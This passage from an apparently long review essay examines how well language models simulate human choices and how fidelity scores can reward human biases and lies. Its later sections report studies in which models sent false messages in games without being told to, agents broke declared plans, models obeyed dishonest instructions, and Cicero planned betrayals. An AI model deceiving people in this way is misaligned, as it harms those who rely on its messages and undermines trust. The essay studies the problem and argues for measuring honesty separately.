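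Describing the participant did not reverse the loss. Binz and colleagues added facts such as age, gender, nationality, education and psychiatric diagnosis to the start of each transcript. The effect on predictions was between −0.02 and 0.02 standard deviations. Even studies of development, where age is known to affect behavior, showed no clear benefit. Persona prompts may still make a simulated population look more realistic, but they did not help predict what a particular person would do, perhaps because the transcripts already contained that person's earlier choices.

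### When people agree

Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SimBench*, reached a more mixed conclusion about post-training. SimBench combines 20 datasets, including opinion surveys, moral dilemmas and choices between gambles. The 45 models they tested had to predict how a group of people would divide among the possible answers to a single question. The score is

S = 100 × [1 − TVD(people, model) ÷ TVD(people, uniform)]

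where TVD, the total variation distance, is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of percentages. For example, if people split 80 to 20 and the model predicts 70 to 30, its distance from people is 0.1. A uniform guess of 50 to 50 has a distance of 0.3, so the model scores 67. In practice the benchmark divides by the average uniform distance for the whole dataset, which avoids dividing by zero when people split evenly.

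The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8, and ten of the 45 models did worse than a uniform guess. Among larger models, post-trained versions scored higher overall. Qwen2.5 72B, for example, scored 13.3 before post-training and 27.6 after.

The benefit of post-training depended on how much people disagreed. Hu and colleagues measured disagreement by normalized entropy, which is 0 when everyone gives the same answer and 1 when people divide equally among the options. Across 13 pairs of base and post-trained models, post-training raised the score by up to 40 points on questions where people largely agreed. The gain shrank steadily as disagreement rose and reached zero at an entropy of about 0.8 (for two options, a split of roughly 76 to 24), above which base models did better.

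A statistical analysis found that post-training directly raised the score by 6.46 points, probably because the models followed instructions better, and indirectly lowered it by 1.74 points by making their answers too concentrated. The models were also poor at predicting how people answer questions about Machiavellian attitudes and conspiracy theories, which developers usually discourage in an assistant.

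Hu and colleagues read token probabilities from the base models but asked the post-trained models to state percentages, such as "Option A: 30%, Option B: 70%". They did so because post-trained models predict much better this way, which *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (2024) also reports. This is sensible for getting the best forecast, but it means the comparison partly measures the ability to state a forecast on request. A model can state accurate percentages and still give the same answer nearly every time when it plays the respondent itself.

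### Why the two main studies differ

Binz and colleagues found that post-training reduced fidelity in every domain they examined, including economic games and risky choices, but Shapira and colleagues found gains in one-shot games and lotteries. Different data cannot fully explain this disagreement, because Psych-201 includes the same sources of repeated and one-shot matrix games that Shapira and colleagues used.

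Correlation and log loss can favor different models even when both are calculated from the same predictions. Suppose people cooperate 40%, 50% and 60% of the time in three games. A post-trained model predicts 1%, 50% and 99%, while its base model predicts 50%, 45% and 55%. The post-trained model correlates better with people (1.0 against 0.5) because it ranks the games correctly, but the base model has the better log loss (0.69 against 1.46) because it is never badly overconfident. Overconfidence is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since accuracy also fell in the study by Binz and colleagues, but they did not report accuracy separately for one-shot games.

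The prompts also contained different information. Shapira and colleagues presented each lottery and one-shot game by itself. In Psych-201, when a participant chose between many lotteries, the prompt for each choice included all the earlier ones. That history favors base models if, as Sorensen and colleagues found, they are better at adapting to examples. SimBench is closer to the tests on single decisions. It presents each question without history and limits how much one confident mistake can lower the score.

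The three studies suggest that post-training helps a model predict the usual answer to a question where most people agree, but hurts when the model has to follow one person's earlier behavior or reproduce a wide spread of answers. How closely people follow textbook theory may matter less than Shapira and colleagues propose, because their one-shot tasks and long games also differ in how much history the players have. A better test, which neither study reports, would score the same one-shot games by both correlation and log loss, with and without each player's earlier choices.

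### Defect or better reasoning

A model that stops making people's mistakes becomes less like them. Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Language Models' Evaluations of Games*, observed this directly by comparing models with both people and theory. They used 121 board games, mostly new variants of tic-tac-toe. For each game, the models and about 20 people who had never played it judged how it was likely to end. For 78 of the games, the researchers could also estimate the result of perfect play.

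From GPT-4 to OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3, the models' judgments came closer to both people's judgments and perfect play. From o3 to GPT-5, they came closer to perfect play but moved away from people. People's judgments accounted for 62% of the variation in perfect-play results (R²), compared with 71% for o3's and 82% for GPT-5's. A model that starts out worse than people can improve by both standards until it reaches their level. Further progress toward perfect play then moves it away from them, so in this case the lower match was a sign of better reasoning.

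Psych-201 does not support the same conclusion in general. Fidelity there fell most in reasoning and psycholinguistics. Better reasoning could explain the loss on reasoning tasks, since people often rely on shortcuts that lead to errors. It is a poor explanation for the loss in psycholinguistics, which includes tasks with no correct answer, such as saying which word another word brings to mind. The experiments by Yuan and colleagues also suggest that better reasoning is not a general explanation, because even random weights made models less like people.

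The bargaining results are no better as evidence that the models play well, because Shapira and colleagues measured only how well the models predicted people, not how much money the models' preferred moves would have earned.

The loss is a defect in a simulator, whatever its cause. A model that reasons well should be able to work out that other people will make mistakes, but the post-trained models in the bargaining games did no better when the prompt explicitly asked for a prediction. These models had to answer without reasoning first, though reasoning may not have helped much, since extra reasoning brought no meaningful improvement on SimBench. Collins and colleagues could instruct o3 to judge games more like a perfect player, but had more difficulty getting GPT-5 to judge them like a novice.

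A delegate benefits from judging a game better, but may not benefit from responding less to earlier behavior. When it negotiates for someone, it has to notice that the opponent rejected the last two low offers, and that the person it represents would rather lose a deal than accept a stingy one. Sorensen and colleagues found that post-trained models were worse at using this kind of information about particular people.

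## When a match score rewards human biases

Some of the human choices that post-trained models fail to predict are mistakes. A model can raise its fidelity score by making the same mistakes if the evaluator scores the model's own choices instead of its predictions of what people would choose. This also requires that people tend to err in the same way and that the test includes questions where they do.

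### One framing problem, three agents

*Behavioral Economics of AI* (Bini, Cong and colleagues, 2026) tests language models on a pair of problems that the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979. In one problem, you have received $1,000 and choose between another $500 for certain and a 50% chance of another $1,000. In the other, you have received $2,000 and choose between losing $500 for certain and a 50% chance of losing $1,000. Both problems offer the same choice between ending up with $1,500 and tossing a coin for $1,000 or $2,000. Most people take the certain $500 when the options are described as gains and gamble when they are described as losses.

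Suppose 70% of people switch in this way and the other 30% take the certain option both times. The table compares three agents with these people. Log loss is calculated on the assumption that each of the two agents with a fixed pattern departs from that pattern 1% of the time.

| Agent | Matches a random person | Total variation distance | Log loss | Consistent choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always takes the certain option | 30% | 0.70 | 3.23 | 100% |
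| Copies the human frequencies | 58% | 0 | 0.61 | 30% |
| Always switches | 70% | 0.30 | 1.39 | 0% |

All three fidelity scores rank the consistent agent last. Per-person accuracy would favor the consistent answer if most people gave it, but here most people switch.

Switching between the options in this example costs nothing on average, because both are worth $1,500. But an agent that switches in response to wording can lose money when someone else controls the wording. Suppose the agent holds the gamble and would pay $10 to exchange it for the certain option when the wording describes gains. If it would also pay $10 to switch back when the wording describes losses, it ends up with the gamble again and $20 less.

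Match accuracy favors an error only when many people make the same one. Suppose 70% of people get a question wrong, split evenly among seven wrong answers. An agent that always answers correctly matches a random person 30% of the time, while an agent that gives each answer as often as people do matches only 16% of the time.

The ranking of agents also depends on the mix of questions. Suppose a test has two-option questions, and 90% of people are right on the ordinary ones and 30% are right on the misleading ones. If 20 of 100 questions are misleading, an agent that is always right matches people 78% of the time, and a perfect copy matches them 77% of the time. If 30 are misleading, the figures are 72% and 75%. The evaluator can therefore reverse the ranking by replacing ten ordinary questions with misleading ones. Under log loss, the copy scores better whatever the mix.

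The conflict disappears if the evaluator asks the agent to forecast what people will do. If 70% of people switch, an agent that predicts 70% gets the best possible log loss, 0.61, and can still choose consistently when it makes decisions with its owner's money.

### A rational baseline plus a correction

If researchers could divide each human choice into a sound part and a biased part, they could score a model on the sound part alone. Teo's review, *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines*, proposes a division of this kind:

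human choice = rational baseline + δ

model choice = rational baseline

The baseline is what standard theory prescribes for the game. The correction, δ, is how far people depart from that baseline because their time, memory and attention are limited. Teo argues that language models retrieve worked solutions from their training text and so avoid those limits, which should make their δ close to zero in well-known games.

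The difficulty is that δ is whatever remains after someone has chosen a baseline. Consider the responder who turns down $20 out of $100. If the responder wants only money, the baseline is to accept, and the refusal is entirely δ. But suppose the responder also dislikes unfairness, and values accepting an offer of x dollars at

x − α(50 − x)

where α is the strength of the dislike and refusing is worth zero. With α = 1, accepting $20 is worth −10, so refusing is the rational choice and δ is zero. With α = 0.2, accepting is worth 14, and a refusal would be a mistake. The refusal looks the same in both cases. To separate reason from bias, a researcher needs to know what the person wants, and a single choice does not reveal that. Teo treats fairness as part of δ, which assumes an answer to this question.

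The claim about models also conflicts with evidence in the same review. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, where the baseline is never to cooperate, GPT-3.5 cooperated 65% of the time and people 37%, so the model's δ was larger than the human one. Models that share money more evenly than people do are also farther from the selfish baseline. Teo could choose a different baseline for these games, but choosing one to fit the models' answers would make the claim impossible to refute.

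Teo proposes four tests for human-like δ but reports no new data. Researchers would check whether δ varies with features of the game, leans in the direction a known bias predicts, depends on a player's earlier choices, and stays stable when they reword the game. The last test is awkward because Teo also lists sensitivity to wording as something δ might contain, and in the framing problem people's choices change precisely because the wording does.

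The proposal still makes a useful distinction between two reasons a model can differ from people. It may fail to reach a sound answer, or it may reach one that people miss. A fidelity score counts both as the same error, so an evaluator needs a separate measure of soundness to tell them apart.

### Preferences and beliefs

Bini and colleagues used such a measure when they gave 12 models from four families 16 classic questions, 100 times each, and classified every answer as rational, human-like (the error most people make) or neither. Six questions concerned preferences, such as attitudes to losses, uncertainty and delay, and the researchers judged risky choices by expected utility theory. The other ten concerned beliefs and tested for errors such as ignoring base rates or small sample sizes. Their correct answers followed from logic or probability.

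The table shows how many questions the largest model in each family answered in a given way more than half the time.

| Model | Preference questions answered as people do (of 6) | Belief questions answered rationally (of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 3 | 8 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 4 | 8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 5 | 10 |
| Llama 3 70B | 3 | 5 |

GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro switched in all 100 runs of the framing problem, like the third agent in the worked example, while Llama 3 70B never switched.

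Newer and larger models shifted in opposite directions on preference and belief questions. Newer models were 27 percentage points more likely than older ones to give the human-like answer on preferences and 41 points more likely to give the rational answer on beliefs. Large models were 33 points less likely than small ones to be rational on preferences and 24 points more likely to be rational on beliefs. An average over all 16 questions would hide this difference. Gemini 1.5 Pro usually agreed with the human majority on only five questions, all of them about preferences.

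Two more realistic tasks gave a similar result. When models forecast the next value in a random series, smaller models overestimated how strongly each value depends on the last, as people do, while larger ones were about right. But the larger models made the same mistake when they forecast five steps ahead. In the other task, models decided how much to invest after seeing a stock's price chart. The larger models' decisions depended more on the visually striking parts of the chart, which also influence people.

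Six questions are a small basis for a general claim about preferences. The classification also favors caution. An agent that gambles in both versions of the framing problem is as consistent as one that gambles in neither, but Bini and colleagues count only the second as rational. They suggest that training on human feedback makes preferences more human-like and that more data and computing power improve beliefs, but they did not test either explanation.

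Role prompts changed the answers only slightly. Telling a model to think as a rational investor who uses expected utility raised the share of rational answers by 4.3 points on preferences and 3.3 points on beliefs. Telling it to think as an ordinary retail investor lowered the share by 3.9 points on preferences. On three questions about risk, the researchers added a summary of Kahneman and Tversky's findings to the rational-investor prompt and told the model to avoid the mistakes described there. Rational answers fell by 29 points compared with the rational-investor prompt alone, and human-like answers rose by 20.

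A language model may imitate a bias after reading a description of it. Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, tested this with loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than equal gains. They showed GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 the abstract of one of three scientific reviews, then offered them coin-toss bets. The reviews estimated the weight of a loss at 1.96, 1.31 or 1.07 times that of an equal gain. The stronger the loss aversion reported in the review, the more loss-averse the models' choices were. The prompt told the models to answer using only the text provided, so some of the imitation came from following that instruction.

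The models' behavior in another of Yechiam and Tarabeih's experiments is harder to excuse. The models were told that two invented currencies, Tenits and Tanas, were worth the same and that people preferred 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas. Anyone would take 12 units over 11 of equal value, so this choice reveals almost nothing about which currency people like. The models still favored the currency that people had chosen, copying a preference that the people in the example might not have had.

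All these models date from 2024 or earlier. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) reports that the latest commercial models no longer make the errors earlier studies found on classic cognitive tests. This agrees with the trend Bini and colleagues found in models' beliefs, but it does not show whether newer models' preferences have become even more human-like. Classic tests are also the ones most likely to appear in a model's training data.

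### Too accurate to be human

Researchers noticed early that correct answers can make simulations of people less faithful. In *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans*, Aher, Arriaga and Kalai (2022) had models play the participants in four well-known experiments. The larger models reproduced the main findings of three, including the ultimatum game. In the fourth, simulated people estimated obscure quantities, such as the melting point of aluminum. Most of those simulated with ChatGPT and GPT-4 gave exactly the right answer, 660 degrees Celsius.

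Aher and colleagues called this "hyper-accuracy distortion". They suspected that it came from the training that makes assistants more truthful, because earlier GPT models did not seem to have it. They also asked GPT-4 for a story about a five-year-old wondering how far away the moon is. The child in the story divided 238,900 miles by 60 miles per hour and got 3,982 hours, or 166 days. A tutoring program based on this model of children would skip explanations they need. But Aher and colleagues noted that some distortions are welcome, such as one that reduces gender bias. An assistant is also better if it knows the melting point of aluminum. The over-rational digital twins in Peng and colleagues' study also combined low fidelity with good answers.

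Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes*, found that the problem may have returned. They built 30 tests from 15 studies of how people protect their accounts and personal data, and scored 12 models on a scale from 0 to 100, with averages ranging from 50 to 64. GPT-4.1 Mini scored 61 and the larger GPT-4.1 scored 50, while more reasoning barely changed GPT-5's score (59 against 60). Li and colleagues connect these results to hyper-accuracy, since people often treat security as a nuisance and take shortcuts. In one setup, 754 of 759 simulated people gave the highest possible answer when asked whether they shred or burn personal documents, and only one mentioned not having the equipment.

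Prompting four models to weigh convenience, effort and trust, as people with limited attention do, raised their average score by 2.6 points. The gain came from tests of behavior and of relationships between answers. Scores on attitudes fell by 1.9 points, probably because people describe themselves in surveys as more careful than they are.

In several of these tests, an agent scores higher if it reproduces an apparent bias. In one of the original studies, people who received a $10 anonymous gift card tended to keep it when offered a $12 card that tracked their purchases, while people who started with the $12 card tended to keep that one. A simulation meant to tell a company how customers will respond should reproduce this pattern, but an agent that manages someone's privacy should not value anonymity differently depending on which card came first.

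The scoring formula for behavior can even favor exaggeration. It uses the ratio r between how often simulated people do something in two versions of a situation:

score = 50 + 50 × ln r ÷ ln 100

for values of r from 1 to 100. A simulation with no effect at all (r = 1) scores 50, which puts the models' average of 56 on these tests in perspective. The formula also leaves out the size of the human effect. If people are 1.4 times as likely to reveal personal information on a casual website as on a formal one, a simulation that matches them exactly scores 54, and one that makes the ratio 10 scores 75. The second simulation shows far more of the human tendency than humans do.

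Asking a model to forecast people's choices avoids rewarding it for choosing badly itself, but this works only if the model expects people to choose badly. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are*, asked models to predict people's choices in 9,831 pairs of gambles. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with the option of higher expected value (the average payoff), compared with 0.48 for people's actual choices. The format of the predictions explains little of this gap. GPT-4o gave a single yes-or-no prediction for each pair, which makes a high correlation with a yes-or-no standard easier to reach, but asking for the percentage of people who would choose each gamble lowered the correlation only slightly.

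GPT-4o's predictions still correlated better with people's choices (0.61) than did the assumption that everyone maximizes expected value (0.48). When Liu and colleagues asked it to predict monkeys' choices, it predicted less rational behavior, and those predictions were closer to what people did.

People make a similar mistake about one another. In a separate task, people and models were shown someone's choices among sets of objects and inferred what that person liked. People tend to make such inferences as if others chose rationally, and GPT-4o's inferences correlated with theirs at 0.97. The model matched people's assumptions about others much better than their actual choices. Evaluators who ask people whether a simulation seems realistic could therefore reward the simulation for being too rational.

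### The right effect with the wrong errors

A model can reproduce a known human bias and still make different mistakes from people. In *CogBattery*, Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave 54 open-weight models text versions of 13 psychological tasks and compared the errors with published human data.

In the Stroop task, a person names the color of a word that spells another color, such as "red" printed in blue. Both people and models make more errors when the word and the color conflict, but the models' accuracy fell much further, from 93% to 56%, while people's fell from 98% to 93%. On the conflicting items, models answered with the word itself 38% of the time, compared with 4% for people.

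In the 2-back task, the participant sees a series of letters and responds when the current letter matches the one two places earlier. People and models both responded wrongly more often to lures, which are designed to resemble a match, than to ordinary letters. But the models responded wrongly to 33% of ordinary letters, compared with 7% for people. The models could see all the earlier letters in the prompt, so they made these errors without the memory load that makes the task hard for people.

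Hou and colleagues also found that people's stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones better than models' stated confidence does. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, people scored 0.71 and the models 0.57. The probabilities that models assigned to their answers scored 0.76 in the 41 models where the researchers could make a good comparison. These probabilities therefore contained information about the models' errors that was missing from their stated confidence.

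Many of these models would pass a test that measured only whether they show the human effect. They would still be poor simulators, because their errors are too large or of the wrong kind, and poor delegates, because they make errors at all. Larger models were not reliably better. Among the nine models with at least 27 billion parameters, the gap with people was small on the Stroop task but large on the 2-back task. Hou and colleagues did not test the leading commercial models, so these results may not apply to them. Nobody gave people the text versions of the tasks, so some of the differences may come from the change of format.

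### What counts as a bias

Unlike the Stroop and 2-back tasks, many questions about preferences have no correct answer. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2023) surveyed the field in *(Ir)rationality in AI* and found no agreed definition of a rational agent. Economists usually ask whether choices are consistent. Some computer scientists instead look for the best decision after "taking into consideration the costs of computation", and by that standard careful calculation can be irrational.

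Suppose comparing five insurance quotes takes a few minutes, and comparing 20 takes two more hours but saves another $30. A person who values an hour at $20 should stop after five, because the two extra hours are worth $40 to them. Herbert Simon, the economist who introduced bounded rationality, called this satisficing, or taking the first option that is good enough. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi add that simple rules, such as counting the points in favor of each option, often work well on new problems and are easier to explain than complex calculations.

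Some behavior that seems irrational expresses what a person wants. For example, someone may refuse an unfair offer on principle. Refusing can also lead to better offers later, once the person is known to reject low ones. An agent that always followed the textbook would give up both the principle and the reputation. Developers who remove such behavior because it is a bias in theory would replace the owner's values with those the theory assumes.

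The case for keeping shortcuts is weaker for machines because their limits are different. An agent that can read the other 15 insurance quotes in a minute for a few cents has no reason to stop at five, and if it stops there as people do, its owner loses nearly $30. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) accepts that biases help people decide quickly, but proposes reducing their influence on training from human feedback so that models reason more carefully.

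Values need a different reply because they vary from person to person, and an agent can match the population without matching its owner. Suppose that 55% of owners would refuse $20 and the agent refuses at random 55% of the time. It matches the population's refusal rate exactly, but on average it does what its own owner wants only 50.5% of the time (0.55² + 0.45²). To respect its owner's sense of fairness, the agent has to ask the owner about it or learn it from them.

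Marin-Llobet and Lehr (2026) argue in *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* that models strengthen human biases, that the effect grows from one generation of models to the next, and that people then absorb the biases from them. The results on beliefs show that not every bias grows in this way. But even a bias no stronger than a human's does more harm in a delegate that millions of people use, because its errors all point the same way and one business partner could learn to exploit them all.

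The framing problem is a harder case than the unfair offer. A person may have a reason to choose differently in its two versions, even though they end up with the same money in both, so that doing so looks like a mistake. Someone who has just received $2,000 may feel the loss of $500 more keenly than a missed gain, and could reasonably pay something to avoid that feeling. This reason doesn't apply when an agent makes both choices and the owner sees only the final balance.

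## When a match score rewards deception

People often lie in laboratory games, so an agent that matches their choices has to lie too. A lie usually harms someone else, who never agreed to the standard used to score the agent, while a biased choice mostly harms the person who makes it or the owner of an agent that copies it.

In a game, deception is a message intended to create a false belief that benefits the sender. This definition is hard to apply to language models, because nobody has established whether they have intentions. Taylor and Bergen (2025), in *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?*, avoid the problem by using a definition from research on animals. A sender deceives when it sends a false signal, the receiver responds as if the signal were true, and the sender benefits from that response. An anglerfish deceives its prey in this sense, whether or not it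 intends to. A factual error that helps nobody is not deception under either definition.

### How often people lie

Economists often study lying with sender-receiver games. In Uri Gneezy's *Deception* (2005), the sender knew how two options would divide money between the players, and the receiver had to choose one without knowing. The sender told the receiver, truthfully or not, which option would pay the receiver more. When a successful lie gained the sender $1 and cost the receiver $1, 36% of senders lied. When it gained the sender $1 but cost the receiver $10, 17% lied. When the gain and the loss were both $10, 52% lied.

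In *Would I lie to you?*, Hurkens and Kartik (2025) argue that these results fit a population with two types of people, those who never lie and those who lie whenever they prefer the outcome of lying. Gneezy had other participants choose directly between the same divisions. In the three versions, 66%, 42% and 90% took the division that favored them. Dividing the lying rates by these figures gives 55%, 40% and 58%, so perhaps half of the people who wanted the selfish division were willing to lie for it, whatever the stakes.

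*The Truth About Lies*, a meta-analysis of 565 experiments by Gerlach, Teodorescu and Hertwig, found that 51% of messages in sender-receiver games were false. It also covered die-roll tasks, in which people roll a die in private and receive more money for reporting a higher number. A fair die shows its lowest number a sixth of the time, so if only 8% of people report that number, about half of those who rolled it must have lied. By this method, the average share of liars was 52%. This is an upper limit, because the people with the worst roll have the most to gain from lying. In coin-flip tasks, where only one side of the coin wins money, the share was about 30%.

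When people lie, they often claim less than they could. *Preferences for Truth-telling* (Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond, 2016) combined 90 studies of such reporting tasks, with 44,390 people in 47 countries. The average report was 0.234 on a scale where 0 is the result of honest reporting and 1 is the result if everyone claimed the maximum, so people gave up about three quarters of what they could have gained by lying. For a die that pays $1 per dot, this corresponds to an average claim of about $4.09, compared with $3.50 for honest reports and a maximum of $6. A 500-fold increase in the stakes made little difference.

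An agent that matches people will therefore be more honest than one that only maximizes its own payoff, but much less honest than most owners and customers would expect. How much it lies also depends on which experiment the human data come from. Gerlach and colleagues estimate that the share of liars is 15 percentage points lower in field experiments than in the laboratory, after allowing for other differences between the studies. So an agent matched to laboratory data could lie more often than people do outside the laboratory.

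### The best-scoring liar

Suppose 40 of 100 human senders lie. An evaluator has a model play the sender and scores it by log loss. An agent that never lies gives zero probability to the 40 lies, so its loss is infinite. Log loss is lowest when an agent matches the human frequencies, so the best-scoring agent lies 40% of the time. The table compares several agents.

| Agent's lying rate | Matches a random sender | Log loss |
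|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60% | infinite |
| 1% | 60% | 1.85 |
| 20% | 56% | 0.78 |
| 40% | 52% | 0.67 |
| 60% | 48% | 0.75 |
| 100% | 40% | infinite |

Log loss even gives a better score to the agent that lies 60% of the time than to the one that lies 20% of the time, although both are 20 percentage points from the human rate. A developer who chose between them by this score would pick the one that lies three times as often.

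Accuracy per person favors the honest agent here only because most of these senders told the truth. In the version of Gneezy's game where a lie cost the receiver $10 and gained the sender $10 instead of $1, 52% of senders lied, so an agent that always lied would match more people than one that never did.

Honesty lowers an agent's match score far less when the data do not show who lied. Gerlach and colleagues' average for coin-flip tasks corresponds to 66% of people reporting a win when only 50% would have had one. An honest agent reports a win half the time and has a log loss of 0.69. An agent that lies about roughly a third of its losing tosses has the best possible loss, 0.64. The gap is small because half of the honest agent's reports are wins anyway and the evaluator cannot tell which human wins were false.

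The evaluator can also ask the model for the probability that a human sender will lie, instead of having it play the game. A model that answers 40% has a log loss of 0.67, the same as the agent that lied 40% of the time, but nobody receives a false message. Shapira and colleagues, who scored models on predictions alone, call play and prediction "fundamentally different". Base models had a large advantage in their persuasion game, but people played only the buyers, so the result applies to predicting purchases, not lies.

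A forecast can understate or overstate how often people lie. A model that predicts honesty may put the probability of a lie at 1%, while one that predicts pure selfishness may put it at 99%. With these senders, their losses are 1.85 and 2.77, so the 99% forecast is worse.

### Three acts with one score

Take a used car with worn brakes. A model could do three different things with the lie that a human seller might tell:

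- It could predict the lie, by estimating a 40% chance that the seller will hide the fault.
- It could voice the lie in a simulation, by playing the seller and telling a simulated buyer that the brakes are fine.
- It could tell the lie to a real person, by selling the car for its owner and writing the same sentence to a real buyer.

A score based only on the match with human sellers can be the same in all three cases. Predicting the lie deceives nobody and could protect a buyer. Voicing it in a simulation is also harmless if every reader knows where it came from. Telling it to a real buyer could cause a crash. The transcripts of the simulated sale and the real one may be identical, so the evaluator also needs to know who received the message.

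The line between a simulation and a real conversation is not always clear. In the persuasion game that Shapira and colleagues used, the buyers were people who did not know that a language model was playing the seller. They could believe the model's false claims and act on them, even though the setting was an experiment. A user can also use a simulated message to deceive a real person, for instance by asking for a scene in which a bank employee requests a password and then sending the text to a real customer.

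The owner's wishes matter less here than they did for a biased choice. An owner who tells an agent to refuse unfair offers loses money when it does, but the car's owner may want the agent to hide the worn brakes, and the buyer would be harmed by that.

### What models do in games with messages

Taylor and Bergen tested whether models misstate their moves without being told to deceive. They gave 18 models a version of Matching Pennies in which the model secretly chooses A or B, then sends a message to the other player, who chooses next. If the choices match, the model earns 20 points and the other player earns nothing. If they differ, the other player earns the 20 points and the model earns nothing. Taylor and Bergen did not mention lying in the instructions, but they told the model to earn as many points for itself as possible.

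A model that has chosen A can gain by saying it chose B, because a player who believes the message will pick A to avoid a match, and the model will win. If the other player believes four messages in five, lying earns 16 points on average and telling the truth earns 4. A message that does not mention the choice leaves the other player to guess and earns 10. An honest agent can therefore avoid revealing its choice, but it earns 6 points less on average than if it lied.

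The researchers ran each condition 144 times per model and counted how often the message misstated the move the model had made. Every model sent false messages in at least some conditions. Eleven of the 18 did so more often in Matching Pennies than in a game where every payoff was zero. Eleven also did so more often when the message came before the other player's choice than when it came after and could no longer affect it. These comparisons suggest that many of the false messages were not random errors.

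The evidence is weaker for Stag Hunt, a cooperative game in which both players do best by making the same choice. Only four models misstated their moves significantly less often there than in Matching Pennies. In Stag Hunt, models often announced the cooperative option and then took the safe one. Taylor and Bergen suggest that this may have been self-protection, or that the models may have handled the numbers badly.

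The highest rate of false messages in Matching Pennies was about 50%. At that rate, a partner can learn nothing about the move from the message, as theory predicts for two fully rational players. A selfish agent with a trusting partner would do better by always lying.

Models that scored higher on two reasoning tests tended to increase their false messages more when lying could benefit them. The reasoning versions of Mistral Small and Qwen3 30B also misstated their moves much more often in Matching Pennies than the versions without reasoning training. Best response and honesty are both standards of soundness, but they conflict here. Better reasoning may bring an agent closer to best response while making it less honest, so an evaluator has to measure the two separately. However, the evidence is only a correlation, and the models with reasoning training may differ in other ways.

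Adding the sentence "Remember that lying is morally wrong" reduced false messages in eight of the 18 models. It eliminated them in GPT-4 Turbo, but Llama 3 70B still sent them at a fairly high rate.

No people played this game, so the results cannot show whether the models were more or less deceptive than people. Brandts and Charness, in *Truth or Consequences*, ran a similar experiment with human players, who sent a message about their intended move before playing. Players' willingness to punish an unfair move depended on whether a deceptive message came before it. An agent that will meet the same people again may therefore gain less from lying than a single game suggests.

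*Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues, 2026) studied a longer game with 20 agents, all running on GPT-5 mini. The agents built up industry and armies and attacked their neighbors to seize industry. They all lost if they used up a shared natural resource. In some versions, each agent could tell its neighbors whom it planned to attack on the next turn. 44% of these declarations turned out to be false even when the agents had no permission to lie, and 65% did when the prompt said that lying was allowed.

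In most false declarations, the agent threatened an attack that it did not carry out, or attacked a different neighbor from the one it had named. Agents promised peace and then attacked in 0.4% to 2% of declarations. Giving agents permission to lie raised the share of attacks on a different target from 17% to 34%, but hardly changed how often they broke promises of peace.

The 44% figure probably overstates deception. Bhandary and colleagues counted any mismatch between a declaration and the next turn's action as a lie, but an agent could have changed its plan after learning what its neighbors had done. They could have separated lies from changes of plan by privately asking each agent for its plan when it made the declaration. The rise to 65% is better evidence of deliberate misstatement, because agents had reasons to change their plans in both versions.

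When Bhandary and colleagues gave the agents a record of their neighbors' past truthfulness, the overall rate of false declarations barely changed. People seem more sensitive to exposure. In an experiment by Abeler and colleagues, participants exaggerated less when the researchers could see the true result of the draw. The two settings are too different for a direct comparison, and Bhandary and colleagues tested only one model.

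### Lying through a machine

People may also be more willing to have a machine lie for them than to lie themselves. Köbis and colleagues tested this with a die-roll task in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (*Nature*, 2025). About 95% of participants were honest when they reported the rolls themselves. When participants delegated the reporting to a machine and could set its goal anywhere between accuracy and profit, only 12% to 16% were honest. A general goal let them benefit from cheating without having to tell the machine to cheat.

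A delegate can therefore be faithful to people's behavior or to their goals. An agent that copied what these participants did in person would almost always report honestly, but one that followed the goals they chose would often cheat. Taylor and Bergen's models also had a general goal, to earn as many points as possible, and many misstated their moves in pursuit of it.

Köbis and colleagues also compared language models with people who acted on someone else's instructions. The models were far more likely than the people to carry out fully dishonest instructions. Prohibitions that named the specific form of cheating reduced this compliance but usually did not eliminate it.

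An earlier system, Meta's Cicero, shows how difficult it can be to combine human-like play with honesty. Introduced in 2022, Cicero plays the board game Diplomacy, in which players negotiate in private and then move at the same time. It chose moves by weighing their expected value against a penalty for departing from a model of human play. This formula has the same form as the one for reward training, with human play in place of the original model. The penalty kept Cicero's moves understandable to the people whose cooperation it needed, and in 40 online games it ranked in the top 10% of players who had played more than once.

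Meta's researchers wanted Cicero to be largely honest, so they had it write messages based on the moves it was planning, but it could still change its plans after sending a message. Peter Park, Simon Goldstein and colleagues argue in *AI Deception* (2024) that some of its deception was premeditated. In one of their examples, Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany to trick England and then promised England its support. Basing messages on planned moves neither made Cicero keep its promises nor stopped it from planning a betrayal.

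### Why simulations need liars

Researchers who study fraud, bargaining or politics could reply that a simulation without liars is useless, and for a simulator they are right. Suppose an online marketplace is considering an inspection that costs $10 per sale and catches every false description, each of which would cost a buyer $50. If 40% of sellers lie, buyers lose an average of $20 per sale without the inspection, so it saves $10 more than it costs. If all the simulated sellers are honest, the inspection appears to waste $10 per sale.

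The rate of lying also has to be right. If only 15% of sellers lie, the expected loss is $7.50 and the inspection is not worth its price, so a simulation with too many liars could lead to a bad decision as easily as one with too few. It may also matter who lies. If Hurkens and Kartik are right that some people never lie, a simulation in which every seller lies 40% of the time has the right number of lies but distributes them wrongly among sellers. A real marketplace could ban the worst offenders, but the simulation would have no such group.

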